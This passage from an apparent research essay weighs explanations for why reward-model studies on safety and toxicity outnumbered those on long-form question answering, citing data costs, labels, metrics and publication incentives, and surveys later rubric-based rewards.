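None of this refutes the claim, because the seven citations were examples, not a full list. Faal and colleagues review several earlier methods that used a classifier or a second language model to steer a language model away from toxic text. Safety was probably well ahead in 2023 if all such classifiers and language models count as reward models, but if only purpose-built reward models count, its lead was small, if it existed.

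### Five premises

No source explains why long-form question answering had fewer reward-model studies than safety. The possible explanations have premises with some support, but it is an inference that any of them accounts for the difference.

| Premise | Support for the premise itself |
|---|---|
| Toxicity had public labels and ready-made classifiers | Faal and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues describe using them |
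| Long answers cost more to compare and take knowledge or sources to judge | Several teams report the difficulty, but none compares the costs |
| Long-form question answering had no agreed definition or trusted metric | Jahan and colleagues state this as an obstacle for the field |
| General helpfulness models absorbed the subject | Inferred from how developers built those models |
| Laboratories kept helpfulness data private and had reasons to publish safety work | Inferred, and the best evidence partly contradicts it |

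### Labels that already existed

Faal and colleagues note that researchers had studied how to detect toxic comments for years before they tried to detoxify language models. The newer field could therefore start with a lot of existing data and tools. Faal and colleagues could run their whole experiment without hiring an annotator because they had 1.8 million labelled comments for training a reward model, about 100,000 public prompts for drawing out toxic text, some 23,000 prompts for testing bias against particular groups, and a free service to score the results.

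However, long answers also had free labels. The ELI5 dataset, with 270,000 questions and answers from Reddit, dates from 2019. Rosset and colleagues gathered 905,000 Stack Exchange posts with an average of 3.4 answers each, and the votes on them were free. Bai and colleagues had already used comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia in the first round of training for their preference models.

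Free labels worked better for safety than for long-form question answering. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments made biased errors but caught most abuse, while a reward model trained only on upvotes ranked language models' answers worse than chance. Votes were of little use until someone worked out what they were missing, as Rosset and colleagues did with their axioms.

The premise that labels already existed also applies only to toxicity. It can explain the papers by Faal and Korbak and their colleagues, but not Anthropic's, because nobody had a million existing labels for whether a chatbot's reply helped someone commit a crime. The largest similar public dataset before Anthropic's had about 5,000 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic put the cost of their crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, and estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

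### The cost of comparing long answers

The red-teaming project shows roughly what a safety comparison cost. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and workers could finish at least two sets an hour. A conversation therefore took at most about six minutes and cost at most $1.90. In a full conversation of four turns, each comparison, including writing the attack, took about a minute and a half and cost less than 50 cents.

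Each WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes. Expert judgments cost Xu and colleagues about $3.25 each, even though the experts worked in familiar fields.

Paid raters do not always have the knowledge needed to judge an answer. Bai and colleagues asked a professional writer and their own model about the old spelling "gaol". Both answers were fluent and confident, but they gave different Latin and French roots. A crowdworker who had not studied the subject would have had to look it up to tell which was right. Bai and colleagues cite dialogues like this one as showing a limit of human feedback, because people stop penalising errors once they are subtle enough. They chose not to focus on honesty in that project because they expected other techniques to work better. Of these sources, theirs comes closest to saying that the difficulty of judging answers kept a team from building a reward for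 accuracy.

But Anthropic collected nearly three times as many helpfulness comparisons as red-teaming ones, so cost did not keep it from gathering helpfulness data. The labels for long answers in Fine-Grained RLHF cost only $4,600, a small fraction of what the red-teaming data cost. A university group that had thought of the design could have afforded this in 2022.

Collecting safety labels has its own difficulties. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed specialists in content moderation before they started, warned workers about upsetting material, and let the people reviewing transcripts preview and skip them. The reviewers seem to have coped well. They rated how upset they felt at 0.31 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, although only 15 people answered the survey. Some attacks also took expertise to judge.

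Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of reward models that judge whether long factual answers are true. There was no general shortage of helpfulness research.

### No agreed definition and no trusted metric

Jahan and colleagues write that a lack of datasets has held back long-form question answering and that researchers have defined the task inconsistently. Some definitions require an elaborate answer, some require a paragraph-length answer written from retrieved documents, and others require a complex question.

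Long-form questions are hard to identify consistently. One test gave language models a written definition and asked them to pick out the long-form questions from two samples of 100 prompts. Using the first version of the definition, Llama-4 found 26% of the long-form questions in one sample and 66% in the other. With a revised definition, a larger share of its selections from the second sample were correct, but the share of long-form questions it found there fell from 66% to 59%. This difficulty makes it hard to pool data from different projects or to tell whether a result from one applies to another.

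But safety researchers had the same problem and went ahead anyway. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and listed what counts as a successful attack among their field's open questions. Pairwise comparisons let researchers postpone the definition, because workers can pick the worse of two replies, or the better of two explanations, without agreeing on what makes one bad or good.

The lack of a trusted automatic metric probably mattered more. Toxicity researchers shared a metric, so they could score their outputs with Perspective API and report that their method beat the last one. The scores were flawed, but they made progress easy to publish. Long-form question answering had only ROUGE-L, which Krishna and colleagues discredited in 2021. After that, anyone with a new method had to pay for human judgments or use a metric that reviewers had good reason to distrust.

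The lack of a good metric is also one of the best reasons to train a reward model, because the model can serve as the metric. It might have attracted researchers to reward models for long answers as easily as it put them off, which weakens this explanation too.

### Absorption into general helpfulness

By 2022 the leading laboratories were building general-purpose text assistants. Anthropic told the workers collecting its helpfulness data to ask for any text-based task, including answering questions, editing documents and discussing plans. Bai and colleagues added summarisation to their preference models' training without losing accuracy, and concluded that there was no reason not to combine general training with more specialised skills.

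A team that believes this has little reason to build a separate reward model for explanations. Teams still do this work but call it helpfulness, so a search for long-form question answering misses it. No source gives this as the reason for the gap, but it fits the counts above, where adding general helpfulness made the two groups equal.

However, the same models also covered safety. Anthropic's preference model judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, yet the red-teaming paper called it a harmlessness model, and Rosset and colleagues classified it under safety. Combining the two subjects in one model affects both equally, and produces a gap only if authors and readers keep naming the model after safety alone, as happened here. Some of the five-to-two ratio therefore comes from how papers were labeled.

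General training did not remove the need for a specialised reward model either. Rosset and colleagues asked several scorers to find the most upvoted answer to an ELI5 question among nearly 50 candidates, most of them answers to other questions. On a measure that gives 100 for always ranking that answer first, OpenAssistant's general reward model scored 12.7, GPT-4 scored 39.6, and ranking answers by length scored 6.2. Any developers who assumed that general helpfulness covered long answers were wrong about at least some of the models available in 2023.

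### What laboratories chose to publish

The last premise is that companies treated helpfulness data as a commercial asset, while safety research earned them goodwill. Part of this premise has support. Bai and colleagues complained that sharing training data was not standard practice among alignment researchers, and worried that such data could become part of a company's "commercial moat", its protection against competitors. They also noted that a company that builds datasets from users' conversations can cite privacy as a reason to withhold them.

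But their complaint covered all kinds of alignment data, and their own releases went against the premise. When their paper came out, they had already released their helpfulness comparisons but not yet their harmlessness comparisons. OpenAI also released its comparisons for both summarisation and WebGPT.

Ganguli and colleagues write that most organisations that test their systems in this way have "strong counter-incentives" to share what they find. Before releasing their own attacks, Ganguli and colleagues listed the risks: bad press from cherry-picked examples, harm to readers, exposure of weaknesses that others could exploit in working products, and the chance that someone would train a deliberately harmful model on the data. Releasing explanations of ordinary topics, such as photosynthesis, carries almost none of these risks.

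Nobody outside the companies knows how much helpfulness data they kept private, so the premise could still be true of the unpublished majority. Based on the public record, it is the weakest of the five explanations. The first is the strongest, provided it refers to toxicity and to labels that were usable with little correction. The cost of checking facts is the second strongest.

### Whether the gap remains in 2026

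Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, allow a rough count by subject. Their section on applications names 46 works:

| Subject | Works cited |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 16 |
| Audio, images and video | 9 |
| Search and recommendation | 8 |
| Harmful responses in dialogue | 5 |
| Robots and games | 4 |
| Professional knowledge in dialogue | 2 |
| Empathy and overall impression in dialogue | 2 |

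Long-form question answering has no category of its own, and the nearest one, professional knowledge, has two works, both about medical chatbots. Safety still has more works than long-form question answering by this measure, but mathematics and code have three times as many as safety, so by 2025 Rosset and colleagues' comparison was between two of the smaller subjects. The section is a brief selection, so a different choice of examples could easily change the smaller figures.

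The tests in the survey also cover safety more than long explanations. Zhong and colleagues describe RewardBench as covering chat, reasoning and safety, and RM-Bench as covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Neither has a section for long explanations.

A 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, gives a different picture, partly because it covers only rubrics. It argues that researchers in open-ended evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety arrived at explicit checklists independently. Of the 17 example systems it sorts by type, only one, OpenAI's rule-based rewards, appears to have been built specifically for safety. The survey groups it with HealthBench because both divide a judgment into small yes-or-no criteria. The survey does not count papers by subject, and neither survey can show which field was larger in late 2026.

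Interest grew after reinforcement learning succeeded on mathematics and code, where programs can check the answer. Researchers then wanted the same kind of reward for questions that have no single right answer, including those that call for long explanations. In 2025 and 2026, separate teams published rubric or factuality rewards for medical advice, science questions, research reports and everyday factual questions.

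These methods also weaken some of the old obstacles. Writing a rubric for one question doesn't require a general definition of a good answer. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for a prompt and another uses it to choose between two responses. The choice earns a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't, so existing better-or-worse labels are enough to train both models.

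A drawback of the new rewards is that they rely heavily on the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. Many of them prompt a general language model instead of training a scorer. Someone who counts every reward for long answers would probably conclude that the research gap has closed, but far fewer of those rewards are models trained to score long answers, while safety has gained a new generation of trained guard models. The same ambiguity about what to count existed in 2023, when the safety count could include borrowed toxicity classifiers.

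Huang and colleagues, who built Long-form RewardBench, write in 2026 that a significant gap remains, by which they mean a gap in testing. Earlier tests used responses of tens to hundreds of tokens, and theirs is the first designed for long responses. The number of rewards could still have grown rapidly despite this gap. Their own test fills part of it, but only 227 of the test's items are open questions, and 239 call for answers from supplied passages.

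The shortage of careful human labels has lasted longer. Huang and colleagues cite the scarcity of good annotated data as one reason researchers are turning to reinforcement learning for long text. Only about 17,000 of the comparisons Jahan and colleagues started with came from a 2023 collection made specifically for long-form answers.
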